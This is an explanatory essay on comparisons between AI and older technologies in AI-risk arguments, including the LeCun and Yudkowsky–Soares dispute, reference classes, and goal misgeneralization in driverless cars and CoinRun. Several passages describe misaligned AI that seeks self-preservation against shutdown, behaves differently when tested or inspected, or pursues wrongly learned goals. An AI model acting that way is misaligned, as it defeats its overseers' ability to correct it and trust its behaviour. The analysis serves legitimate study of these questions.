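# Comparisons with other technologies in arguments about AI risk

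## How other technologies enter the debate about AI risk

People who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older technologies, such as cars, aircraft, rockets, space probes, nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons and electricity. They use some of these comparisons to reassure and others to warn. Aviation and nuclear power have long accident records, but the AI systems that cause the most worry have none, because they would be more capable than any now in use.

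A well-known argument for calm comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from 2023, he likened the task of making AI safe to the task of making jet airliners safe, which took decades of fine tuning and careful engineering. His argument can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

Premise 1: Early cars and aircraft were dangerous, and engineers made them safe through decades of testing and gradual improvement.

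Premise 2: Advanced AI resembles cars and aircraft in the respects that made this possible. In particular, early mistakes will do limited harm, and engineers will be able to learn from them.

Conclusion: Engineers will make advanced AI safe in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two founders of the field of AI safety, draw the opposite lesson from other machines in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. According to Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point to space probes and reactors whose builders failed even with careers and immense sums of money at stake:

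The first premise is that the engineers who built space probes and nuclear reactors were careful and had every reason to succeed, but some of their projects still failed.

The second premise is that keeping a superintelligence under control is harder than those projects, because its developers understand it less well and may get only one attempt.

Conclusion: An attempt to control a superintelligence with anything like present methods will fail too.

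Both arguments are based on accurate history, since airliners did become very safe and careful engineers did lose spacecraft. The two sides disagree about whether AI resembles airliners or space probes in the respect that determined those outcomes.

The two sides also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. LeCun calls making advanced AI safe a complicated engineering problem that researchers have not begun to solve, since they lack even a good design for a superintelligent system. By Adler's account, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people could solve the problem by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if failures left anyone alive to try again. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much harm early mistakes would do. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that thousands of passengers died in aviation's process of trial and error. In a statement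 that appears in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a forum post about his views, LeCun grants that slight errors with AI may hurt some people, as errors with cars and aircraft have, but denies that they will wipe out humanity. The aviation record cannot settle whether AI errors would do so, because no aircraft has ever been capable of wiping out humanity.

### Models, agents and misaligned aims

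Judging either argument requires a rough idea of what AI developers make. A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers *train* the model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as they would for a program that calculates income tax. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that they show the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever it makes mistakes so that it performs better. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. In a later stage, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. LeCun describes a common version of this in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. The model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system then adjusts its numbers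 to score good outputs higher and bad ones lower.

This training procedure produces behaviour that scores well but no explanation of that behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn are inscrutable to it, and that it does not understand how the models do most of what they do.

An *agent* is a model that takes actions with tools. A simple chatbot only returns text, whereas an agent receives a goal, often in ordinary language, and works towards it in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer. Developers connect the model to these tools with additional software called scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus, an agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. A mistake by such an agent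 can result in a completed purchase rather than just a bad answer.

A system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The word does not imply malice or feelings. A mild case would be a model that learned to flatter the people who rate it because pleasing them earns high scores. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews arguments about more serious cases, in which people could lose control of AI. In one, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to misalignment combined with self-preservation. The idea is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off. They add that skill at deception, programming and long-term planning would make a misaligned system more dangerous and harder to control. Another argument in the review concerns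 only systems that combine advanced capabilities, the ability to plan and act as agents, and strategic awareness, so it would not apply to a chatbot that flatters its users.

### Terms for comparing technologies

Every comparison has a *source*, the familiar technology it starts from, and a *target*, the AI system it is used to draw a conclusion about. Likewise, if a father tells his daughter that she rides a bicycle well and will therefore manage a moped, the bicycle is the source and the moped is the target. Scholars of metaphor use a similar pair of terms. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, gives the example of war as a source for talk about argument, which is why people "attack" or "defend" a position.

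In a comparison between AI and another technology, the target (AI) needs at least as much care as the source, because the disputants may have different machines in mind. LeCun is thinking of a future system with hard-wired objectives that its outputs cannot violate. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a superintelligence produced by something like today's training. One can believe that LeCun's kind of machine would be safe and the other kind would not. The useful question is then which kind companies are likely to build, which cannot be settled by facts about turbojets.

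A *competence failure* occurs when a system does harm because it perceives, predicts or acts badly. For example, a route planner might direct a driver towards a bridge that the council demolished last year. A *goal failure* occurs when a system does harm by competently pursuing an objective other than the intended one. The planner might correctly find the fastest route but send a stream of lorries past a school gate, because its makers specified only speed. Better maps would prevent the first failure but not the second, and they might make the second worse by helping the planner find more short cuts. Misalignment leads to goal failures, so it matters whether a driverless car crashes because of poor perception or a poor objective.

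Two more terms describe how far a technology has developed. A *prototype* is a system that has worked at least once, under conditions its builders chose. A home-made drone that has flown across a garden on a windless day is a prototype. *Reliable control* is justified confidence that a system will stay within intended limits across the conditions it will meet, at a stated failure rate. The automatic switch on an electric kettle is an example, because its manufacturer can test it over many thousands of boils, in hard and soft water, and state how often it sticks. The drone's owner has no comparable figure, and another flight in calm weather would do little to provide one.

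LeCun relies on this distinction in the TIME interview. He says that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He adds that it would have been stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree about the jet, but they fear that developers will have a working superintelligence, a prototype in the sense just given, well before they can reliably control it.

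### The range of comparisons

Older machines are only a small part of what people have compared AI to. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | What the analogies concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Software, a black box, a brain, an alien |
| Operation | How AI works | An evolutionary process, an optimization process, a pattern-matcher |
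| Relation | How people relate to AI | A tool, an animal, a slave |
| Function | How people use AI, or could use it | Electricity, the internal combustion engine, nuclear weapons |
| Impact | Unintended risks, benefits and side-effects | An environmental pollutant, a source of unanticipated risks |

Most of the older technologies fall under function. Maas also notes what each analogy emphasises to policymakers, and the differences are large. Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to its spread across industries and its effect on inequality, while comparing it to nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states and to proliferation. Neither comparison leads people to ask whether engineers can keep the technology within its intended limits. Comparisons with aircraft, space probes and reactors do, but these have no entries of their own among the 55 on Maas's list, which he does not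 present as exhaustive. Other scholars have not filled the gap. *Metaphors for AI*, which first appeared in November 2025, mentions sustained academic attention to phrases such as "stochastic parrot" (a dismissive name for language models) but no academic study of the metaphors in AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment".

Comparisons with animals, aliens and biological evolution are common in arguments about AI risk, but they fall outside this report because none of the three is a technology. They are mostly about how minds form and what those minds come to want, and they provide no examples of engineers succeeding or failing at controlling a machine they had built.

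### Three uses of an analogy

A comparison can explain an idea, give the listener a mental picture, or serve as one of the cases used to estimate a base rate, which is how often something happens among similar cases. The speaker offers the comparison as evidence only when using it to estimate a base rate. The same sentence about aircraft can serve any of these purposes.

Adler opens his review with the example of a Mars landing. He observes that engineers have only approximated the conditions in their tests until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere. The example illustrates how a system can pass its tests and then encounter something they left out. It would illustrate this just as well if every Mars landing had succeeded.

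*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that building robots that take over the world would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, rather like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He said the passage was not really serious. The comparison shows how foolish he thinks the designers of a dangerous AI would have to be, but it gives no independent reason to expect that designers will avoid those mistakes.

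In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun says that making AI safe will happen "as with every new technology", by iterative refinement. This is a claim about all new technologies, so their history is evidence for or against it. If a fair number of technologies never became safe in this way, or did so only after irreparable damage, the claim would lose much of its support.

Speakers can pass from one use to another without noticing. Adler introduces the book's probes and reactors as "intuition" for how hard it is to succeed on a first try, which sounds like a picture. In the next paragraph he reports that, after learning more of this history, aligning a superintelligence looks increasingly hard to him. By then the failed projects are working as evidence, although nobody has said how many comparable projects succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded on this point. In *Won’t AI differ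 from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the website of their book, they answer the title's question with a plain yes and say that analogies with AI apply only in narrow ways. They even name a respect in which AI could be easier to manage than a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot choose the physics of a reactor, whereas people who fully understood an AI could make many choices about how it thinks. (They add that nobody is anywhere near such understanding.)

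Pictures can still do harm. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read a description of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order measures, while those who read of a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most participants in both groups still preferred law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group. Changing a single word had shifted opinion about policy without adding a fact about crime. Maas also remarks that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That seems right for pictures but is less convincing for a base rate, which leads to a prediction that can be wrong.

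A base rate requires a *reference class*, which is a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule and used to estimate how often something happens. People tend to omit the rule. In *IABIED book review core arguments and counterarguments*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the reviewer described advanced AI as one more powerful technology, like the internet, nuclear energy or biotechnology. The reviewer called this the "outside view", which means forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. A commenter objected that the reviewer had merely picked a reference class, or even just a particular analogy, and given it the name of a method. The objection has force because the reviewer lists nuclear energy as an ordinary technology, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat the nuclear reactor as a warning, and without a rule for choosing cases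 either side can cite nuclear energy in its favour.

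## When a comparison counts as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy: two things, the source and the target, are alike in certain respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target has that feature too, or one like it. Nobody has yet observed the feature in the target, and the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true, so the argument can support its conclusion but does not guarantee it.

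Comparisons vary greatly in how much support they give a conclusion. Engineers can predict some of the stresses in a planned structure by taking measurements from a system of water pipes, because the equations for an ideal fluid match those for a twisted solid. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument is at the other extreme. He noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants. Comparisons between AI and older technologies are closer to Reid's argument than to the water pipes, because no known equations cover both an airliner and a superintelligence.

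### What makes an analogy a good one

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because irrelevant resemblances are very easy to find. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", for swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", for line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

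Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a better method in 1966. She put the source and the target in the two columns of a table and paired their features row by row. Some rows record known similarities, some record known differences, and the rest contain features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. John Maynard Keynes had earlier named these three groups the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The conclusion of the argument is that the target has a feature from the third group, which the speaker expects but nobody has checked.

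Hesse also required a causal link, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature in question. Reid's argument does badly here, since he gave no reason to think that the Earth supports life because it turns on its axis. She also ruled out an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to the source. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

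The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards these conditions as sound in spirit but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. He also called for an experiment to settle the matter. Settling questions about superintelligence by experiment would be more dangerous, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a failed experiment would kill everyone.

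Paul Bartha, another philosopher of science, reduced the matter to two requirements. The speaker must state how the known similarities are connected to the outcome in the source. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, meaning that nothing critical to it is known to be missing there. In geometry, for example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes and rectangles differ a great deal, but only the differences that affect the proof for rectangles count against the guess. To look for them, one lists the proof's assumptions and checks whether any is known to fail in three dimensions.

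A closer resemblance can make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 the scientist Christopher McKay cited them to suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles the Mars of today more closely than it resembles the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold hinders life.

No formula can determine whether a comparison counts as evidence. The philosopher John Norton argues that each good analogy depends on particular facts about the two things compared, and that no general rule can replace knowledge of those facts. Bartha (2020), who has done as much as anyone to make analogical reasoning explicit, also accepts that it has no universal logic.

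### Shared relations and surface resemblance

Psychologists take a similar view of analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Water and electric current look nothing alike, but people reason quite well about current by thinking of water in a pipe. By the same standard, the case for comparing a chatbot to a nuclear reactor depends on whether they share a relation that bears on safety, such as a process that speeds itself up faster than its operators can respond, and not on whether they resemble each other.

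People tend to recall cases that match on the surface. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino gave people new scenarios with the same underlying structure as films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to come up with a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. People get better at recalling structural matches as they gain expertise in a subject, and in ordinary life things that look alike often do work alike. Even so, the first comparison that occurs to someone in a debate about AI may come to mind because of a surface resemblance, so how easily they thought of it is not evidence that it is apt.

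The shared relations also have to be the ones that produce the outcome. The analogy between the swans and the line segments is worthless even though their relational structures match perfectly.

### Four questions to ask of a comparison

These requirements can be put as four questions, which apply to any comparison between AI and another technology:

1. What outcome does the speaker expect to carry over from the source to the target?
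2. What caused that outcome in the source?
3. Is that cause present in the target?
4. Does a relevant difference block the outcome?

A *relevant difference* is a difference between source and target that removes the reason for expecting the same outcome. It is worth looking for one even when the cause is present in the target. Suppose a gardener's neighbour grew good tomatoes because he watered them every day. The gardener waters hers every day too, but her plants stand in the shade of a garage, so the watering does not produce good tomatoes. The colour of her watering can is also a difference, but it has no effect on the tomatoes.

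How much a comparison has to establish depends on how strongly its conclusion is worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments meant to show that a claim is probable from arguments meant to show only that it deserves investigation. A single lost space probe is enough to show that careful engineers can overlook something, but far more evidence would be needed to show that the developers of a superintelligence almost certainly will overlook something.

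### An example: bridges

Consider the claim that bridges are safe, so AI can be made safe. In full, the argument might run as follows:

Premise 1: Bridges are safe.

Premise 2: AI is like a bridge, because engineers design and build both.

Conclusion: Engineers can make AI safe.

The outcome to be carried over is safety, which for a bridge means very rarely collapsing under the loads it meets. A bridge has no objective, so the comparison provides no evidence about goal failures without a further argument. The word "can" is also vague. It might mean that success is possible given enough time, or that it will come in the ordinary course of development. People who cite bridges to reassure others usually need the second meaning.

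Premise 2 is wrong about why modern bridges are safe. Engineers also designed and built the bridges that fell down. Modern bridges are safe because engineers can calculate the forces on a structure before they build it, test samples of steel until they break, and design the bridge to carry much more than the expected load. Inspectors then look for cracks. When a bridge does fail, investigators can usually find out why, and later designers change their methods. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind in 1940, for example, designers of suspension bridges paid much closer attention to the effects of wind.

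Some of these causes are present in AI. Developers can test a model far more cheaply than anyone can test a bridge, and they can run many thousands of trials on the same model before releasing it. They also examine failures and change later versions. But they have no counterpart to the calculation of forces. They understand poorly how models work, so it is hard for them to predict behaviour in conditions they have not tested. Safety margins are also hard to define. An engineer who expects 40-tonne lorries can design a bridge to carry 80 tonnes, but nobody can say what the equivalent margin would be for a model's honesty.

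Whether a relevant difference between AI and another technology prevents the same outcome depends on which AI the speaker has in mind. When a bridge collapses, engineers can investigate, and other bridges are still standing. The same is true when a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price. But if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure, as engineers do from collapses. A bridge also behaves the same way whether or not someone is inspecting it, but a capable AI agent may not.

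The argument therefore gives fair support to the modest conclusion that engineers can make limited AI systems dependable in conditions they can test, but very little to the same conclusion about superintelligence. It may still be possible to make superintelligence safe, since the failure of an analogy removes only one reason for believing its conclusion, and there may be others. The pessimistic version of the argument, that some bridges collapse and so AI will go wrong, has the same weakness until someone identifies a cause of collapses that is also present in AI.

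A defender of the bridge comparison could repair it by replacing Premise 2 with the claim that AI developers can predict most failures before release and survive the rest. This would be a much better argument, but it would be about AI and would depend little on the comparison with bridges.

### Choosing a reference class

A speaker who compares AI with many technologies instead of one is estimating a base rate, and the estimate depends on the reference class. The table below lists seven technologies and two possible rules for choosing the class. The outcome, in the last column, is whether a single accident has ever destroyed a town or emptied it for good.

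| Technology | Rule A: engineers can reach a faulty one and repair it | Rule B: one failure could ruin a town | Has one accident ruined a town? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes | No | No |
| Airliners | Yes | No | No |
| Passenger lifts | Yes | No | No |
| Large dams | Yes | Yes | Yes (Johnstown, 1889) |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes (Pripyat, 1986) |
| Communications satellites | No | No | No |
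| Space probes | No | No | No |

Suppose someone wants to know how likely advanced AI is to cause a disaster on this scale. If they count technologies that engineers can repair, they find five cases, two of which have ruined a town. If they count technologies whose failure could ruin a town, they find two cases, and both have. With no rule for what to count, they get two in seven. The estimates range from 29% to 100%, even though all the facts are correct. Adding bicycles and toasters to the list would lower the 29% figure but provide no new information about AI.

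The sample is far too small for these percentages to mean much, and both rules have defects that are common in real arguments. Rule B comes close to choosing cases by their outcome, because people know that a reactor can ruin a town partly because one did. To apply Rule A, one must already know whether engineers will be able to repair a faulty superintelligence, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

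Yudkowsky and Soares use both space probes and nuclear reactors as warnings, but neither rule in the table puts the two in the same class. Nobody can reach a probe to repair it, but its loss kills no one, whereas people can reach a reactor to repair it, but its failure can kill people. Careful people with strong motives to succeed built both, and some still failed. A class based on that similarity would also have to include careful projects that succeeded, such as most airliners.

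At the other extreme, a class may have only one member. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raised this difficulty in 2021, along with possible biases in the historical record. The review also finds that scholars use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be the same, such as drawing lessons about what not to do. Such a lesson can be useful even if it comes from a single case, as long as nobody uses it to estimate how often an outcome occurs.

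Disputes over reference classes can look like disputes about history. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. One comparison is between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but get no second chance with an existential risk. Koçak and colleagues say the two disagree about whether the historical pattern applies to unrecoverable risks, and they label this a factual disagreement. But the dispute is over whether AI belongs in the same class as those earlier technologies, since the two men do not seem to disagree about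 any past event.

### The charge that analogies pass for models

Some critics would drop most of these comparisons. Matthew Barnett, who co-runs the AI company Mechanize, has argued that people often choose analogies about AI risk for the picture they evoke, and that speakers and listeners then mistake the picture for a model of how AI works. One of his examples compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear its keeper's face off when grown. Barnett asks why the speaker did not choose a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee shows it is logically possible for a well-raised creature to turn on its keeper, but he doesn't think it shows that this is likely with AI, and he suspects that people choose the comparison because the image is frightening.

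Barnett accepts analogies used only to explain or illustrate. He wants anyone who claims a base rate to search for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the analogy. For the most part, he would prefer that they make detailed claims about AI itself.

His complaint about the chimpanzee is fair. The comparison doesn't explain what makes adult chimpanzees dangerous, so nobody can check whether training would put the same thing into an AI. The retriever comparison has the same problem until someone explains why retrievers are gentle. If they are gentle because breeders kept the gentle dogs over many generations, we can at least look for a similar process in AI, since developers also favour models that behave well. We would then need to ask whether selecting for good behaviour produces good aims in a machine, as it seems to in a dog.

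Defenders of analogy have three main replies. The first is that the systems people worry about do not exist yet, so nobody can study them directly. A theory of how today's models think would help, but nobody has a complete one, and reasoning from today's models to future systems is itself an analogy. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish analogies, but a speaker still has to give reasons for choosing one analogy over another.

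Extrapolating from trends does not easily avoid comparison either. Barnett describes his expectations as a fairly simple extension of current trends, in which AIs will be born into human society, fill roles made for humans and befriend hundreds of millions of people. A critic replied that this language evokes the reassuring associations of children growing up without defending them. Barnett answered that he had clearly marked the passage as a picture and not an argument. That seems a fair defense of the passage, but the critic's point also applies to extrapolation in plain language. Anyone who expects future AI to behave like present AI is using present AI as the source of a comparison, and must still ask what makes present models behave well and whether it will last. Present models are a better source than chimpanzees because future systems will probably have more in common with them, but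 that similarity may also make people too confident in the comparison.

Finally, analogies can help people quickly find where they disagree. If one person says that an AI is like a dog and another says that it is like a chimpanzee, they may soon discover that they differ over whether good behaviour in training is a sign of good aims. One commenter suggested that writers should present a plausible rival to their favourite analogy and explain why theirs fits better, which would partly answer Barnett's complaint about selection.

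The podcast study offers some evidence that such help is needed. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that 82% of the pairs had conflicting conclusions. They looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. In an average pair, 40.1% of these were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, and only 19.0% were about facts, although facts made up 38.6% of the premises. Across the whole podcast, speakers left about a third of their causal premises unspoken, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. These numbers come from a single podcast and rely on the judgement of language models. Human reviewers checked the models' extraction of the arguments on a sample of 200. If the numbers are roughly right, people most often disagree about causal premises, which a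 bare comparison leaves out.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a sharper version of the charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a fictional story. By their count, the chapter that makes the main case for misalignment contains a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but practically no research on real models. They add that a theory is in practice unfalsifiable if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it.

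The three have a stake in the matter. Drago's *Technocalvinism* describes Mechanize as a company dedicated to "the full automation of the economy", and the book's proposals for strict international control of AI chips would presumably make that goal much harder to reach. A commercial interest does not make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to check which examples they chose and which they left out. The same check applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who have spent much of their careers on the opposite view.

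In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, a commenter who signs as S.K. concedes that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is an unfortunate quirk, then restates the book's claims without the parables. Training gives an AI, at best, the goals that it rewarded, which may differ from those the developers wanted. Developers cannot adequately test a solution, because the best models probably know when someone is testing them. A model that could not survive without humans would also have nothing to gain by attacking them.

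This last point weakens one of the essay's main pieces of evidence. Barnett and colleagues observed that millions of people used AI every day and rarely, if ever, caught it plotting to kill everyone. If weak systems have no reason to try, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the same thing, so the observation does little to decide between the two theories. It does not support Yudkowsky and Soares either. Anyone who expects AI to behave well until it is too late to respond should offer another way to test that theory, so the complaint about falsifiability has some force.

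Clara Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but in her review, *More Was Possible*, she finds the book full of examples that do not quite make sense and describes its thesis as "selectively permeable to evidence". She argues that the book's claim about having only one attempt makes sense only if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it, so that work on earlier systems teaches nobody anything useful about later ones. She finds just two sentences on such a leap in the introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on a leap, but Collier disagrees.

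Collier also asks whether Yudkowsky and Soares name the right cause in their book. They stress that developers grow AI systems through training instead of crafting them by hand, and say that we should therefore expect strange aims. Collier points out that Yudkowsky also expected strange aims in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. If he would draw the same conclusion either way, the fact that AI is grown cannot be his whole reason for it. This does not refute him, since different causes can lead to the same result. But readers who accept the point about growing have not yet seen the argument he used to rely on, that an AI's values would shift as it rapidly improved itself.

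### The same criticisms applied to the optimists

Barnett and colleagues make many comparisons of their own, and several are open to the objections they raise against the book. For example, they say that repeated testing and adjustment made cars, planes, electricity and "countless other technologies" much safer. Every example they name is a success, and they give no rule for choosing them, which is the same problem as with the chimpanzee comparison.

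They also reject Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AIs to young dragons, which will roast their owners when they mature, however slowly they grow. They object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. But a few paragraphs earlier, they use an example that does not exist either. They ask the reader to imagine genetically engineered humans, bred over many generations until they could easily defeat everyone else, and claim that the intermediate generations would give people time to notice problems and adjust. The example shows that intermediate stages could exist, but not that people would use them well.

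Their best-known example is a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say this could be a plot to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence, and so is the idea that friendly AIs are secretly hostile. The reasoning about the colleague is sound because it rests on an excellent reference class, since people have eaten food from colleagues countless times and poisonings are extremely rare. People also know a lot about what their colleagues want because they are human too. No comparable record exists for AI systems powerful enough to gain from a plot, so the low base rate for poisoned cookies does not carry over to them.

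In *The future of AI is already written*, an earlier essay about their company's plans, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that someone will inevitably build AI agents that can replace human workers completely. They compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley by the easiest path. The comparison is harmless as an illustration, but it isn't evidence of inevitability, because it assumes that people can no more steer technology than water can steer itself.

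The optimists meet the demand for evidence better, at least for present systems. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them in later versions. This record is about AI itself, so it is better evidence than anything about cars or planes. They also compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle range in which developers can still correct mistakes. But the record doesn't cover that range, because OpenAI could withdraw or retrain each of those models whenever it chose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can work on AI while it is weak, and they warn about the systems that come after that.

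## Driverless cars and goal failure

Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book concerns the aims of AI systems, which are hard to picture in a machine that nobody has built. Driverless cars make aims easier to picture, because people know what a car is for and a passenger can tell when it has taken her to the wrong place.

Suppose a passenger asks a driverless car to take her to the airport, and it misjudges a wet bend and slides into a barrier. The car was going to the right place by a sensible route but drove badly, a competence failure that better sensors or steering might have prevented. The car could also drive perfectly and still fail her, either because someone gave it the wrong objective or because it learned a different goal from the one its designers wrote down.

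### "As fast as possible"

In NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a passenger who tells a driverless car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. When the passenger complains that this isn't what they asked for, the car answers that it is exactly what they asked for. The car has a *misspecified objective*, meaning that the objective given by its designers (or, here, by its passenger) leaves out something they wanted. Better driving would not help, since a car with quicker reactions could take the corners even faster.

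The passenger could add "without making me sick", but that would still leave out stopping at red lights and not frightening cyclists. Designers of real cars have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, Wolchover (2020) quotes Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford computer scientist who studies human-robot interaction. Sadigh says that anyone on the street would say they want "collision avoidance" from a driverless car, but that people have many other preferences too. Cars that are extremely safe go too slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel ill, which can also happen when designers specify only speed.

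Sadigh has often found herself stuck in San Francisco behind a driverless car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Wolchover presents the car as following its programmers' instruction to avoid contact with moving objects. That is one possible explanation. If the car recognised the bag and stopped anyway, its objective was at fault. But if it mistook the bag for a dog, the problem was competence, and better perception would have got it moving again. A driver waiting behind it could not tell which had happened, because the car would stop in either case.

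Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers will never complete the list of things people want. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore consult them. Wolchover explains the idea with a game in which a robot can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Booking without asking therefore has an expected value of 10. If every value in the range is equally likely, Harriet would accept the room 60% of the time, and the rooms she accepted would be worth 30 to her on average. Asking her first therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Russell and his collaborators proved that asking is generally the better choice unless the robot is completely certain what she would do.

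A car built on this principle would ask the passenger how much discomfort she would accept to catch her flight. But it would be impractical to ask before every corner. The proof also assumes a robot that already aims at what is good for Harriet. Giving a machine that aim is a different problem, because a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right one.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

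A *wrongly learned goal* is a goal failure in which training produces a goal that matches the intended one only in the training situations. Researchers usually call this "goal misgeneralization". The standard demonstration dates from 2021 and used a far simpler system than today's models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, published at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to score is to reach the coin, which earns ten points.

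During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The network still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in every training level, so the score favored neither, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the network ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

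A network can "ignore" the coin and still get it often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may come only from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who judged the network's goal by counting coins could easily have got it wrong.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues define the failure more strictly. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The system need not have a "desire" or even represent a goal internally. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it had an expert companion to copy. When the researchers swapped the expert for a companion that visited the spheres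 in the wrong order, the agent kept skilfully following it and lost more and more points, although it could observe the losses. It did much worse than an agent that did nothing. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a competence failure and would usually do little harm.

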